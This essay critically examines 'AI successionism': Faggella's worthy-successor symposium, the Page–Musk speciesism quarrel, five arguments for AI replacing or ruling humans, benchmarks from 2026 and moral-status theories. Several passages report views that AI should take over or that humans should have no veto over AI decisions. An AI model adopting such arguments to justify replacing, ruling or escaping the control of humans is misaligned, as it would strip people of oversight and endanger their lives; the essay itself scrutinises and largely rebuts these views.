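Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to think about which AI would deserve to take over. He defines a "worthy successor" as a mind so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel met people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, but had to agree to name only the keynote speakers. Former congressman Brad Carson, a keynote speaker, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

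Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should take charge of its own evolution and ours, and that only some humans would survive. A researcher from a large AI company said he didn't mind if no humans survived. Samuel takes the guest list as evidence that the view is no longer fringe. The list does show that people in the industry are interested in the view, but not that they agree with it, since Carson was on the list too.

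Faggella told a *WIRED* reporter in 2025 that his group doesn't advocate destroying humanity and would, if anything, prefer to slow AI down, because a rushed AI might be an unworthy successor.

### Page, Musk and the charge of speciesism

Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist during a quarrel at a party, which Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates to 2013 and Samuel dates to 2015. Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Animal-rights philosophers popularised the word in the 1970s.

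The physicist Max Tegmark heard Page and Musk argue and described the exchange in *Life 3.0* (2017). In his account, Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds go free. Musk kept asking how Page could be sure that these minds wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page accused Musk of treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon.

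Musk gave a harsher account in court in Oakland in April 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page "said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk was suing OpenAI, and the story supported his claim that he had founded it as a charity to counter Google. Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026), in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*, say that CNN asked Google for comment but don't report an answer. Tegmark's account is safer to rely on because he had no lawsuit to win. In it, Page expects a good outcome, which is different from accepting human extinction, though he may have said both.

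The charge of speciesism has some force. Bentham argued that the number of an animal's legs is no reason to ignore its suffering, and if an AI could suffer, being made of silicon would be no better a reason. But someone who gives equal weight to equal interests can't dismiss the deaths of eight billion people who want to live. A person can object to speciesism towards pigs without thinking that pigs should replace humans. To argue from equal weight to replacement, Page would have to add that each AI's interests count for more than a human's, or that there would be vastly more AIs.

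### Musk's bootloader

In 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then hands control to it. On 5 October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

Many readers took Musk's post as a conversion to successionism. In *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026), Mother Jones interpreted it as a vision of AI trampling humanity on its way to colonising the universe. The magazine asked Musk's company xAI whether successionism was now its policy and got no immediate reply. Émile Torres, a philosopher and persistent critic of such views, collects other reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026). The cognitive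 scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, took it to mean that humans are building a successor species, and challenged other X users to say whether they thought Musk was right.

The post doesn't say that humans should disappear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the same image more explicitly in 2017, in a passage that Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes. He guessed that humans would either be the bootloader and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch", or find a way to merge with the machines, which he preferred. Musk said on a podcast on 1 December 2026 that he wants a future in which humanity and AI both develop, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026). In the same interview, Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026) reports, he again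 told the story of Page's accusation, in which he defends humanity. He may hold both views, but he no longer describes being a bootloader as bad luck, as he did in 2014.

### Torres on the word "successionism"

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026), Torres argues that the label "AI successionism" covers only people who would let AIs replace us, and hides a larger group who reject that but still want "posthumans" to take over from biological humans. This group wants an AI that does what people ask, so that they can merge with machines or upload their minds (run copies of them on computers). Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist because biological humanity would end either way.

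Altman's merge could leave as few biological humans as Moravec's scenario, in which humanity fades away like an aging parent, but it matters whether people may refuse. If half a town uploads itself and the other half does not, the human species continues in the second half. Calling both views "pro-extinctionist" obscures whether people have that choice.

Torres applies the term to Scott Alexander, who has said he opposes AIs killing humans or trampling on their interests. Torres's evidence includes an open letter in which Alexander wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". The letter shows that he wants such an AI built at some point, but that is compatible with wanting humans to survive. Torres's argument about consent is stronger. They say that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want digital beings to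 take over. They cite no survey, and the true number must be somewhat higher, but a few hundred people in the technology industry plainly have no mandate from everyone else.

### Five arguments for succession

Successionists tend to use several arguments at once, so a critic can refute one without changing anyone's mind. The table separates five of these arguments, and the last column shows whether each depends on the worth claim.

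| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Does it use the worth claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit | More intelligent beings deserve more power. AI will be more intelligent than humans. | AI deserves more power than humans. | Only if intelligence earns power by making a being worth more |
| Value | The world should contain as much consciousness, or other value, as possible. AI could hold far more of it than humans. | AI should take humanity's place. | Yes, but with consciousness as the scale instead of intelligence |
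| Moral judgement | Whoever judges best between right and wrong should decide. AI will judge better than humans. | AI should decide. | No |
| Inevitability | AI will take over whatever people do. People should accept what they can't prevent. | People should accept succession. | No |
| Heirs | People should gladly pass the world on to their heirs. AIs are humanity's heirs. | People should gladly pass the world on to AIs. | No |

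#### Merit

Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If so, more intelligent beings will tend to gain power, since power helps with nearly any goal. But this definition makes it harder to see why they would deserve that power, since a skilled burglar is also good at achieving his goals. Sutton's phrase "greater beings" suggests that the smarter being is also worth more, but he would need a separate argument for that.

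#### Value

Faggella told the New York symposium that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame further and feel kinds of bliss we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

Nobody knows whether an AI can be conscious, so people might give up the only conscious life they can be sure of for a machine that feels nothing. Faggella would probably agree that a worthy successor has to be conscious, which makes it more urgent to find a test for consciousness.

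Samuel has a different objection, which is that value is always value to somebody, and humans are valuable to humans. I doubt this would persuade a convinced successionist, because a conscious AI would be somebody too, and its life could be valuable to it.

A better reply is that the argument doesn't require anyone to be replaced. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom make this point in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), which considers minds that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. Suppose these minds get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans keep 0.01 per cent. Total well-being would be only about one part in ten thousand lower than if the machines got everything. A successionist who insists on the last 0.01 per cent is asking for eight billion deaths in return for that small gain. If humans kept their share, they might be almost as well off as if they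 had kept everything, since an economy run by such minds would be enormously rich.

#### Moral judgement

Samuel reports that successionists expect AIs to become our moral superiors and therefore think it wrong to align them with human values. Yoshua Bengio, who like Sutton has won the Turing Award, denies that anyone can count on AIs becoming morally superior. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he writes that nobody currently knows how to make a superhuman AI behave morally, or even as its developers intend.

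Recognising a moral superior is also a problem. An AI might be right about everything anyone could check, and then announce that people with an IQ below 100 should stop having children. Anyone who believes the AI judges better has a reason to go along with it, and refusing means using human values to check the AI, which the successionist wanted to stop. Successionists can answer that moral opinion has improved before and that each improvement shocked people at the time, but many changes for the worse also shocked people.

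Estlund's distinction between an expert and a boss applies here too, since an AI could advise people without being in charge of them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who appeared on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, holds roughly this view. He thinks of a worthy successor as a wiser civilisation in which AIs are tools that help people think more clearly about what is good.

#### Inevitability

Sutton argued to Patel that AIs, or humans augmented by AI, are bound to succeed us. His argument has four steps. First, nobody speaks for all of humanity or can settle how the world should be run. Second, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

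I would question the first step. Governments have no common view on most things, but nobody is known to have cloned a person in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep, because many countries banned it and few scientists wanted to try. AI would be much harder to stop because, unlike human cloning, it could help win wars and make people rich. That makes succession likely on Sutton's assumptions, but not certain.

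People who call this succession inevitable are often helping to bring it about. Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026 that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to, and that he didn't want to (Nairametrics, *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years*, 2026). In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo recounts that an employee of a large AI lab told her nobody can now prevent superintelligence from arriving, and that once it does, he sees no alternative to an AI ruling humanity. He would have preferred another outcome, but he feared extinction more. He's right that the work would go on if he resigned. But if everyone in his position reasons like this, their belief that superintelligence can't be stopped will help make it true.

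Even if AI will eventually take control from humanity, it doesn't follow that it should. Death is inevitable, but that doesn't mean doctors should hasten it. Michael Parekh's newsletter post *AI: ‘Handoverism’* (2026) describes the idea that humanity "will, or should" hand control of its future to AI, and those two claims need separate arguments. Verdon tries to connect them through physics, by urging people to join in with the universe's tendency to build systems that find and use more energy. But wildfires also use up energy very effectively, and people put them out, so using more energy doesn't make something worth supporting.

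#### Heirs

The economist Robin Hanson makes the most careful version of this argument. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he says evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them and indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. He thinks future AIs are literally our descendants. In the general theory of natural selection, as he explains it, a descendant is any later thing that resembles an earlier thing because the earlier thing caused it to. DNA is one way to cause that resemblance. If your novel influences other novelists, their books are your descendants too.

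By this definition, even a pebble that you kick into other pebbles has descendants, though Hanson says they aren't valuable ones because they share so little with you and soon stop rolling. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging inherit many of our features, need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and can spread widely. Advanced AIs qualify, in his view, because they are taking in nearly all of our culture. The lab researcher at Faggella's symposium argued more simply that the human spirit will, in a sense, live on because companies trained AIs on human writing.

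Hanson's third condition is hard for a successor AI to meet, because our other descendants include our children, and an AI that replaced them would have done them as much harm as possible. His distinction between descendants and rivals also depends on timing. An AI built in 2036 will descend from people alive today, but for a girl born in 2026, it will be a rival that appeared when she was ten.

A post called *why i am not a successionist* disputes the premise that AIs are our heirs in the relevant sense. The writer accepts that our own line may change beyond recognition, as it has since our ape ancestors, but distinguishes this from a case in which chimps raised llamas for meat, and the llamas became clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the chimps and took over the planet. The writer would prefer a future with our actual descendants in it, even if it held less total happiness.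 Hanson could reply that this is only a preference for DNA. That may be true, but parents have that preference very strongly, and his own case relies on parental feeling.

Sutton also compares AI to a child. In David A. Price's 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, Sutton asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who misbehaved. They wouldn't, but parents also don't build a child in a year, sell monthly access to it, or expect it to displace their other children, as advocates of succession expect AI to displace people.

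*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that these ideas spread among people who build AI because they resolve a conflict. These people believe their work could kill everyone, but they also want to be heroes working for a good future. The conflict goes away if human extinction is part of that future. This explanation is plausible for some people in the labs, but it doesn't fit Hanson well, since he is an economist and doesn't build AI. It also doesn't show that the ideas are false, since a comforting belief can be true.

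### Bostrom's cosmic host

Kant put superior minds on Saturn, and Jenyns thought higher beings might live partly off our suffering. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), describes a modern counterpart to these beings in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). The cosmic host is the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. It might be God, or it might consist of superintelligent AIs that other civilisations have already built. If we live in a computer simulation, it might include whoever runs it.

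Bostrom reasons that powerful beings who can affect one another would probably have norms, as countries have treaties. A civilisation that creates a superintelligence adds a new member to this community, and he thinks it would be prudent, and perhaps morally right, to create one that respects the norms and gets on with the other members. He recommends humility, because humans who insist that their own values must win everywhere may be behaving like an arrogant newcomer, and a lowly one, given how far above us the other members would be.

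An AI can be a good neighbour to beings in other galaxies and still leave Earth to the people who live here, so this isn't successionism. The norms might also protect us, because a member of the host that could one day meet someone stronger has a reason to favour rules that protect the weak. Jenyns mentioned no such rules among his higher beings.

Nobody has seen the host or knows what it wants, and Bostrom is open about how speculative the idea is. He suggests that a superintelligence could work out the host's norms better than we can, but this brings back the problem that we can't check the AI's verdicts. If it reported that the host wanted humanity to make way, we couldn't confirm it. Johnson complained that Jenyns explained our pain by a benefit nobody could conceive of, and appealing to norms nobody can examine is open to much the same objection.

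### Where AI ranked in late 2026

The merit argument requires that AI rank above humans in intelligence, and whether it does depends on what intelligence is. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), an influential paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, argued that an early version of the language model GPT-4 showed signs of general intelligence. The first version of the paper used a definition from an earlier dispute over ranking people, which described intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience.

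The definition came from a statement by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson that 52 researchers signed and the *Wall Street Journal* published in December 1994. They were responding to the dispute over *The Bell Curve*, in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray had argued that intelligence increasingly decides who gets ahead in America, and that genes may partly explain differences in average IQ between races. The signatories said that Black Americans scored lower on average than white Americans and that the tests weren't biased against them, but that nobody had a definitive explanation for the gap. They also said the findings didn't dictate any social policy. After criticism, Bubeck and colleagues removed the reference to the statement.

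This definition calls intelligence a single general capability, so anyone who uses it has half decided, before looking at any results, that minds can be ranked on one scale. The definition still sounds reasonable, and where it was printed doesn't make it wrong.

Some of the latest results are hard to rank. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players must discover the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5 per cent. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two scores, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

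| Harness | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's models | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with features OpenAI designed | 99.9% |

A harness is the software around a model that shows it the game and passes on its moves. OpenAI's features help the model manage what information it keeps available during a long game. The first score is the right one for comparing Astra with a competitor's model, but the second may be fairer for comparing it with a person, since people can remember what they did ten minutes ago without outside help. Ranking Astra against a human on this test therefore requires deciding how much of the software counts as part of Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation said that it wasn't claiming Astra was a general intelligence.

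There is less room for dispute in mathematics. The research institute Epoch AI keeps a set of extremely hard problems called FrontierMath Tier 4, and in July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Few mathematicians, if any, could solve that many of these problems alone.

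OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled person a few days. But Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that a human still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which was no longer the best model by the autumn.

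In late 2026, AI did not yet outdo humans at every mental task, though Noah Smith expects it to eventually. It would be rash for critics of succession to rely on this for long, since one who cited ARC-AGI-3 in March would have needed a new example by September.

The value and moral judgement arguments depend on different rankings, which none of these tests provides. A machine could solve every problem in FrontierMath and have no experiences. On Faggella's own view, such a machine would be an unworthy successor and would have less of what he values than a sheep does.

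## What the history does and does not show about AI precedence

Opponents of AI successionism can point to slavery and eugenics as a warning. The table compares the main historical cases with the argument for AI precedence and lists the weakest step or steps in each.

| Case | What decided the rank | Who devised the measure | What the higher party could do | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle on slavery | Ability to deliberate | Aristotle, a free Greek | Rule and use | Placement and precedence |
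| Sepúlveda on the Americas | Writing, laws and customs | Sepúlveda, a Spaniard | Rule, after a war | Placement |
| Jenyns on higher beings | Rank on the chain of being | Jenyns, a human | Use humans as humans use animals | Precedence |
| Race science | Facial angle and skull capacity | European and white American doctors | Use, when slaveholders cited it | Scale and placement |
| Galton's eugenics | Fame | Galton, a well-connected Englishman | Replace | Placement and precedence |
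| Brigham on immigrants | Army test scores | American psychologists | Keep people out | Placement |
| *Buck v. Bell* | Test scores and a look at a baby | American psychologists and Virginia officials | Rule, and end a family line | Placement and precedence |
| The T4 killings | Mainly ability to work | German doctors and officials | Kill | Worth |
| AI succession | Test scores, or consciousness | AI companies and researchers | Rule or replace | Worth and precedence, if AI does come out ahead |

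The placement claim was weak in six of the eight historical cases, so the natural defence for anyone ranked lower seems to be showing that the ranking is false. Humans may not be able to use that defence against AI.

### Who gains from a ranking

Cave argues that people have used intelligence to justify hierarchies with themselves at the top. He contrasts Plato, who wanted a radically new politics, with Aristotle, who used mental ability to defend existing arrangements. In the colonial period, he says, European technology made conquest possible, and the conquerors then cited it as proof of their superior minds.

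The table mostly supports him. Nearly everyone who devised a measure belonged to a group that did well on it. Galton and the Nazi racial hygienist Fritz Lenz did rank other peoples' minds above their own, but neither concluded that his own people should give way to them. People can sincerely rank others above themselves, though they seem less willing to act on that ranking when they would lose something by doing so.

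AI looks like an exception, because humans write the tests but AI may outscore them. Cave cites the researcher Kate Crawford's 2016 remark that the loudest warnings about superintelligence came from affluent white men, whose position had long rested on a claim to superior intelligence. He thinks these men face a dilemma, because they would have to either give up that position to the machines or give up the idea that intelligence entitles anyone to it. This may explain some people's unease, but people can also fear a stronger being without believing that its intelligence entitles it to rule.

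Humanity as a whole may lose from a ranking that puts AI first, but some humans would gain. If a city council lets an AI set its budget because the AI is more intelligent than the councillors, the company that trains and updates the AI gets paid and can change what the AI does. The other citizens may then rank lower than before relative to the company's owners.

None of this shows that the ranking is false. Arguing that intelligence isn't real because eugenicists measured it commits the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Karl Pearson, who wanted races to struggle for survival, also developed the standard measure of correlation, which medical researchers use every day. Cave doesn't commit the fallacy, as his caution about psychometrics shows, and he says it would be "quixotic" to give up the word "intelligence".

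The origin of a claim matters when it shows that someone would have reached the same conclusion whatever the evidence. Charles White counted even Africans' supposedly better memories as a sign of their lower rank, so his conclusion is not evidence about Africans. A company's assurance that its own model is wise deserves little weight for the same reason. Who paid for a mathematical proof doesn't matter if anyone can check it.

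### A ranking that might be true

The many false placement claims of the past are weak evidence that the claim about AI is also false. Long, Galton and Brigham compared humans with other humans, and differences in schooling, health or freedom could explain most of what they saw. They also relied on substitutes for ability, such as fame. An AI that solves research problems in front of mathematicians directly demonstrates ability, at least in mathematics.

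People can still mistake familiarity with a test's content for intelligence. The Army tests favoured recruits who had grown up with phonographs and Crisco, and an AI might do well on a test because its training included similar questions. People can also underrate ability. Jefferson found a reason to discount every example of Black talent that anyone showed him, and humans now have the same motive to discount what AI does. He suspected that Banneker had help from a neighbour with his almanacs, and a critic who dismisses a machine's proof because the machine had help may be making the same mistake.

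### If humans outrank sheep

Even if AI comes to outdo every human at every mental task, Jefferson's remark about Newton implies that this would give it no right to own anyone. But Jefferson was comparing one human with others, and most people follow a different rule for sheep. They eat them and, if asked why this is acceptable, may say that humans are more intelligent. The consistency challenge applies the same reasoning to AI and humans.

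1. Humans may use sheep because humans are far more intelligent.
2. If so, a being far more intelligent than humans may use humans.
3. AI may become far more intelligent than humans.
4. So AI may one day be entitled to use humans.

The argument is valid, and premise 3 is getting harder to deny. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject premise 1, for example by giving up eating sheep, or reject premise 2.

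Many people accept something like premise 1. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* cites evidence that people give more moral status to beings they consider more intelligent. But intelligence isn't their only reason for putting humans first. In *Humans first*, Caviola et al. (2022) asked whether mental capacity or species membership explains this preference, and most participants still favoured humans when the animals had equal or more advanced minds. Many people who cite intelligence to defend eating mutton would probably not change their minds if they learned that sheep were as intelligent as humans.

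### One rescue under four views

In a hypothetical case, a hospital basement is flooding and a rescuer can reach only one of three rooms. Colin, an average man, is trapped in the first, and Nadia, the best mathematician of her generation, is trapped in the second. The third holds the only copy of an AI more intelligent than either of them. The AI is assumed to be conscious and to want to go on existing, and the example leaves aside what any of the three might later do for other people. In a second version, Colin is on a ventilator, and someone could switch it off to keep the AI running.

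| View | Colin or Nadia? | A human or the AI? | Switch off Colin's ventilator for the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Equal claims | Equal claims | No |
| Scalar | Nadia | The AI | Yes, if the gap in status is large enough |
| Sentience (Singer) | Whoever would lose more | The AI, if it would lose more | Possibly |
| Relations or species | Equal claims, unless the rescuer knows one of them | The human | No |

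The ventilator case matters more to the argument about precedence, because rescuers often have to choose between beings of equal status. Killing Colin for the AI's sake treats him roughly as people treat sheep.

#### The threshold view

On the threshold view, premise 2 is false. Sheep fall below the level of mental capacity that gives full moral status, while humans and the AI both reach it. The American political philosopher John Rawls showed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) how a capacity that comes in degrees can support equality. Points inside a circle are at different distances from the centre, but all are equally inside it. Rawls called being inside the circle a range property. His range property for people is having at least a minimal capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of one's own good. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes the same point with a map of New Jersey.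 Princeton is in the middle and Hoboken is on the edge, but both are equally in the state.

Jeff McMahan and Richard Arneson, two other philosophers, doubt that a threshold can be this important. Suppose it is 50 points, as in the earlier example with invented scores. A being with 51 points has full status and one with 49 does not, though they differ by only two points, while a being with 1,200 has no more status than the one with 51. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* describes a version that McMahan considered in 2008, in which status rises by degrees until it reaches the threshold. This makes the change less abrupt, but it doesn't explain why status stops rising, or why it stops just where ordinary humans are.

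New Jersey's border is arbitrary too, but courts need it to know which laws apply. A moral threshold also needs some reason for being there. The political philosopher Ian Carter argues that once people have the minimum ability to run their own lives, respecting them means not grading that ability any further. A bank clerk who knows that a customer is a competent adult doesn't test how sensibly she will spend her money. This explains why differences below the threshold matter and differences above it don't. But someone who already thinks one person is worth more than another may regard the refusal to compare them as mere politeness.

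The ability to refuse also helps to explain why status levels off. Colin can understand what somebody plans to do with him and say no, which gives others a reason to seek his agreement before they use him. Nadia might refuse more eloquently, but her refusal wouldn't count for more. This explanation doesn't cover infants or people with the most severe mental disabilities, who can't refuse in this sense. Waldron includes them by considering a whole human life, in which such abilities normally develop but sometimes don't, through misfortune.

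#### Status above the human level

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel finds human equality attractive, but in *Superhuman Moral Standing* he asks how a being might still rank above humans. One way is to have far more of whatever gives humans their standing, such as pleasure or rationality. He points out that people who feel more strongly or reason better don't get extra consideration, so there is plausibly a level that is "good enough". To rank above humans, an AI might need so much more of the capacity that it differed from them in kind.

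Schwitzgebel also suggests that an AI could have some quality that humans entirely lack and can't imagine, as a sea turtle can't imagine cryptocurrency. He admits that he can describe this only abstractly. The possibility can't be ruled out, but a quality that nobody can describe isn't a reason to give an AI precedence over humans now.

Even if an AI did have higher status, premise 2 wouldn't follow. Clarke and Savulescu compare moral status with the British peerage, in which an earl ranks above a baron and may walk ahead of him in a procession, but may not kill him. Colin's protection against being killed depends on what he is like, which doesn't change when a more intelligent being arrives. If humans may use sheep, it must be because sheep lack some trait that would protect them, and Colin still has that trait even if the AI has much more of it.

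The philosopher Ingmar Persson argues that if beings with higher status sacrifice humans to save themselves, they are only doing what morality allows, so humans can have no moral objection. That is true only if higher status includes permission to sacrifice others, which is what he needs to show. Nicholas Agar thinks we shouldn't create such beings at all. In his view, justice puts the worst off first, and ordinary humans would be the worst off in a world shared with superior beings.

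#### The scalar view

The scalar view leads most directly to AI precedence, and it also ranks Nadia above Colin. At least one serious philosopher accepted a similar conclusion about people. Hastings Rashdall of Oxford wrote in *The Theory of Good and Evil* (1907) that the well-being of countless Chinese and Black people, and perhaps their existence, would have to be sacrificed so that a much smaller number of white men could live a higher life. Waldron treats this as the kind of view a defence of equality has to answer.

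A defender could try to avoid the result by letting status rise more slowly at higher scores. For example, a being's status could be its score divided by the sum of its score and 10. Someone with 80 points then has a status of 0.89, someone with 120 has 0.92 and a machine with 1,200 has 0.99. The humans are nearly equal, and the machine counts for only about 1.1 average humans. But a sheep with 10 points has a status of 0.5, more than half of Colin's. To lower the sheep's status without widening the gap between the humans, the defender needs a curve that rises steeply just below the human level and then flattens out. Such a curve is very close to a threshold and needs the same kind of justification.

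#### Sentience in place of intelligence

Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation* (1975), rejects premise 1. He thinks equal interests deserve equal weight whoever has them, so a sheep's pain matters as much as a similar pain in a human. He quotes Jefferson's letter to Grégoire in support. On this view, an AI that feels nothing has no interests to weigh, so the rescuer should ignore it. *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, a paper on computing with living neurons, reports a related argument that moral status depends on having a wide range of good and bad experiences, and that human-like intelligence alone doesn't confer it.

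Intelligence can still matter indirectly. The same article allows that the structures needed for human-like intelligence might also make richer experiences possible. And Singer doesn't think that killing a chicken is as bad as killing a human. According to *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*, part of his reasoning is that humans have different capacities and that people who love them would suffer from their death. If the AI in the basement has a thousand years of projects ahead of it, it may lose more by being destroyed than Colin would by dying. So Singer's view removes the merit argument for succession but leaves the value argument, at least for anyone who adds up well-being across individuals.

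Sentience is also very hard to detect in a machine. *Why the Epistemic Objection Against Using Sentience as Criterion of Moral Status is Flawed* defends sentience as the criterion against the objection that nobody can yet measure it. It is right that a quality can matter before anyone can measure it, but the rescuer in the basement still has to decide what to do without that measurement.

#### Relations and species

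The American philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, rejects the idea that Sesha's moral status depends on her mental capacities. She grounds that status in human relationships, beginning with the fact that everyone is some mother's child. Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans more directly, arguing that "it's a human being" gives other humans a reason to help, whereas "he's white" gives no reason at all. On both views, premise 1 is false because humans put other humans first for being human, regardless of intelligence.

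Clarke and Savulescu reply that "he's white" seems just as compelling to a white supremacist. They also describe McMahan's "superchimp", a chimpanzee that acquires the mind of a ten-year-old child. It seems wrong to give it less protection than such a child because of its species. *Moral uncertainty and the farming of human-pig chimeras* quotes a similar argument about extinct relatives of modern humans, that denying them moral status merely because of their species is "the height of bigotry". The quoted passage also raises the question of why species should matter more than genus or family.

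These objections succeed against the claim that only humans have full moral status, but they are weaker against the claim that humans may favour each other. A mother may rescue her own son before a neighbour's, though she may not kill the neighbour's son for his organs. An AI could likewise rescue another AI before Colin without being entitled to switch off his ventilator. Such partiality won't stop a hostile AI, but it gives humans a reason to refuse when successionists ask them to step aside willingly.

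#### When the rescuer isn't sure

Clarke and Savulescu consider a rescuer who doesn't know whether a superior "post-human" has a higher status than a human or the same status. They recommend saving the post-human, because that is the right choice if its status is higher and isn't wrong if the two are equal.

Their argument depends on knowing that the post-human has at least human status, and nobody knows this about an AI. An AI might feel nothing, in which case the rescuer would be leaving Colin to drown to save a piece of equipment. The rescuer could average over the possibilities, but there is good reason to distrust this method, because it favours whoever imagines the grandest being. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI counts for nothing, a 45 per cent chance that it counts as much as Colin, and a 5 per cent chance that it counts for 12 Colins. The average is 0.45 + 0.6 =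 1.05, so the AI wins against Colin's 1, and more than half of its total comes from the least likely possibility. If someone suggests that the AI might count for 1,200 Colins, a one in a thousand chance of this is enough for the AI to win.

### Handing decisions to a wiser AI

An AI could also rule humans without counting for more than they do. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, proposes that AIs eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog, a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay while visiting the research organisation Forethought, expects future AIs to be more virtuous than people as well as cleverer and faster. They would change their values when they met better moral arguments. The proposal sets conditions for the hand-off:

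- strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims
- real skill at philosophy, which professional philosophers could help to judge
- a willingness to revise their values
- stable preferences that change only for good reasons
- great intellectual superiority, before they take most decisions
- a record of good decisions in less important work, such as running a company

These conditions answer the common objection that an AI can become more intelligent without becoming more moral. Myers and Everett make this point in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* Bentham's Bulldog agrees that intelligence isn't enough and wants separate evidence of good character.

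The essay also argues from history that, since almost every past society enslaved, tortured or oppressed people without seeing much wrong with it, ours is probably making terrible mistakes too, which wiser decision-makers might correct. That is a good reason for humility. But in many of these cases, the people who did the harm, including Sepúlveda and the officials who sterilised Carrie Buck, believed that they were the wiser party and were acting for the general good. The people they ruled often saw the mistake much sooner. Banneker didn't need a better moral theory than Jefferson's to see what was wrong with slavery. The history therefore also supports letting people refuse what wiser beings plan for them.

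Bentham's Bulldog opposes a human veto, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The beginner would certainly make Carlsen play worse, but the rules of chess define winning, and nobody else has to live with the result. If the beginner's house were at stake, he should have a say in whether the game went ahead, however badly he plays. The essay also compares handing control to AIs with electing representatives, but voters can dismiss representatives at the next election. It suggests a legal way for humans to take back control if the hand-off happens early, but later on this would work only if the AIs agreed to give up control.

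It is still hard to recognise a moral superior, because philosophers disagree about many of the questions the AI would have to settle. Once people have good evidence of the AI's skill, Bentham's Bulldog would ask it whether it has discovered a moral truth or only something it likes. This is reasonable if the AI's skill on questions people can check carries over to questions they can't, but nobody knows whether it does.

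The essay offers a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AIs decide how to use the rest of the universe. This compromise is much easier to accept, since no human lives in another galaxy or has an obvious claim to one. It also gives up most of the AIs' claim to rule humans. Humans would still depend on the AIs to keep the bargain.

### Counting AI without putting it first

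Many people in this history came to harm because others denied that they had full minds. Edward Long claimed that Africans had no arts or sciences, and Hoche called asylum patients mentally dead. People who deny that an AI could matter morally might be repeating the mistake, and companies that sell AI labour would benefit from it.

But a denial can be convenient and still be true. Long's readers could have talked to Francis Williams, and they knew from their own experience what a human mind was like. Companies train AIs on a lot of human writing about feelings, so an AI may describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any. *Artificial Persons* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by arguing that personhood, rather than sentience, best captures what is likely to matter morally about AI systems. This would make the question easier to investigate, but it would also mean that a being that feels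 nothing could have a stronger moral claim than a sheep in pain, which many people will find hard to believe.

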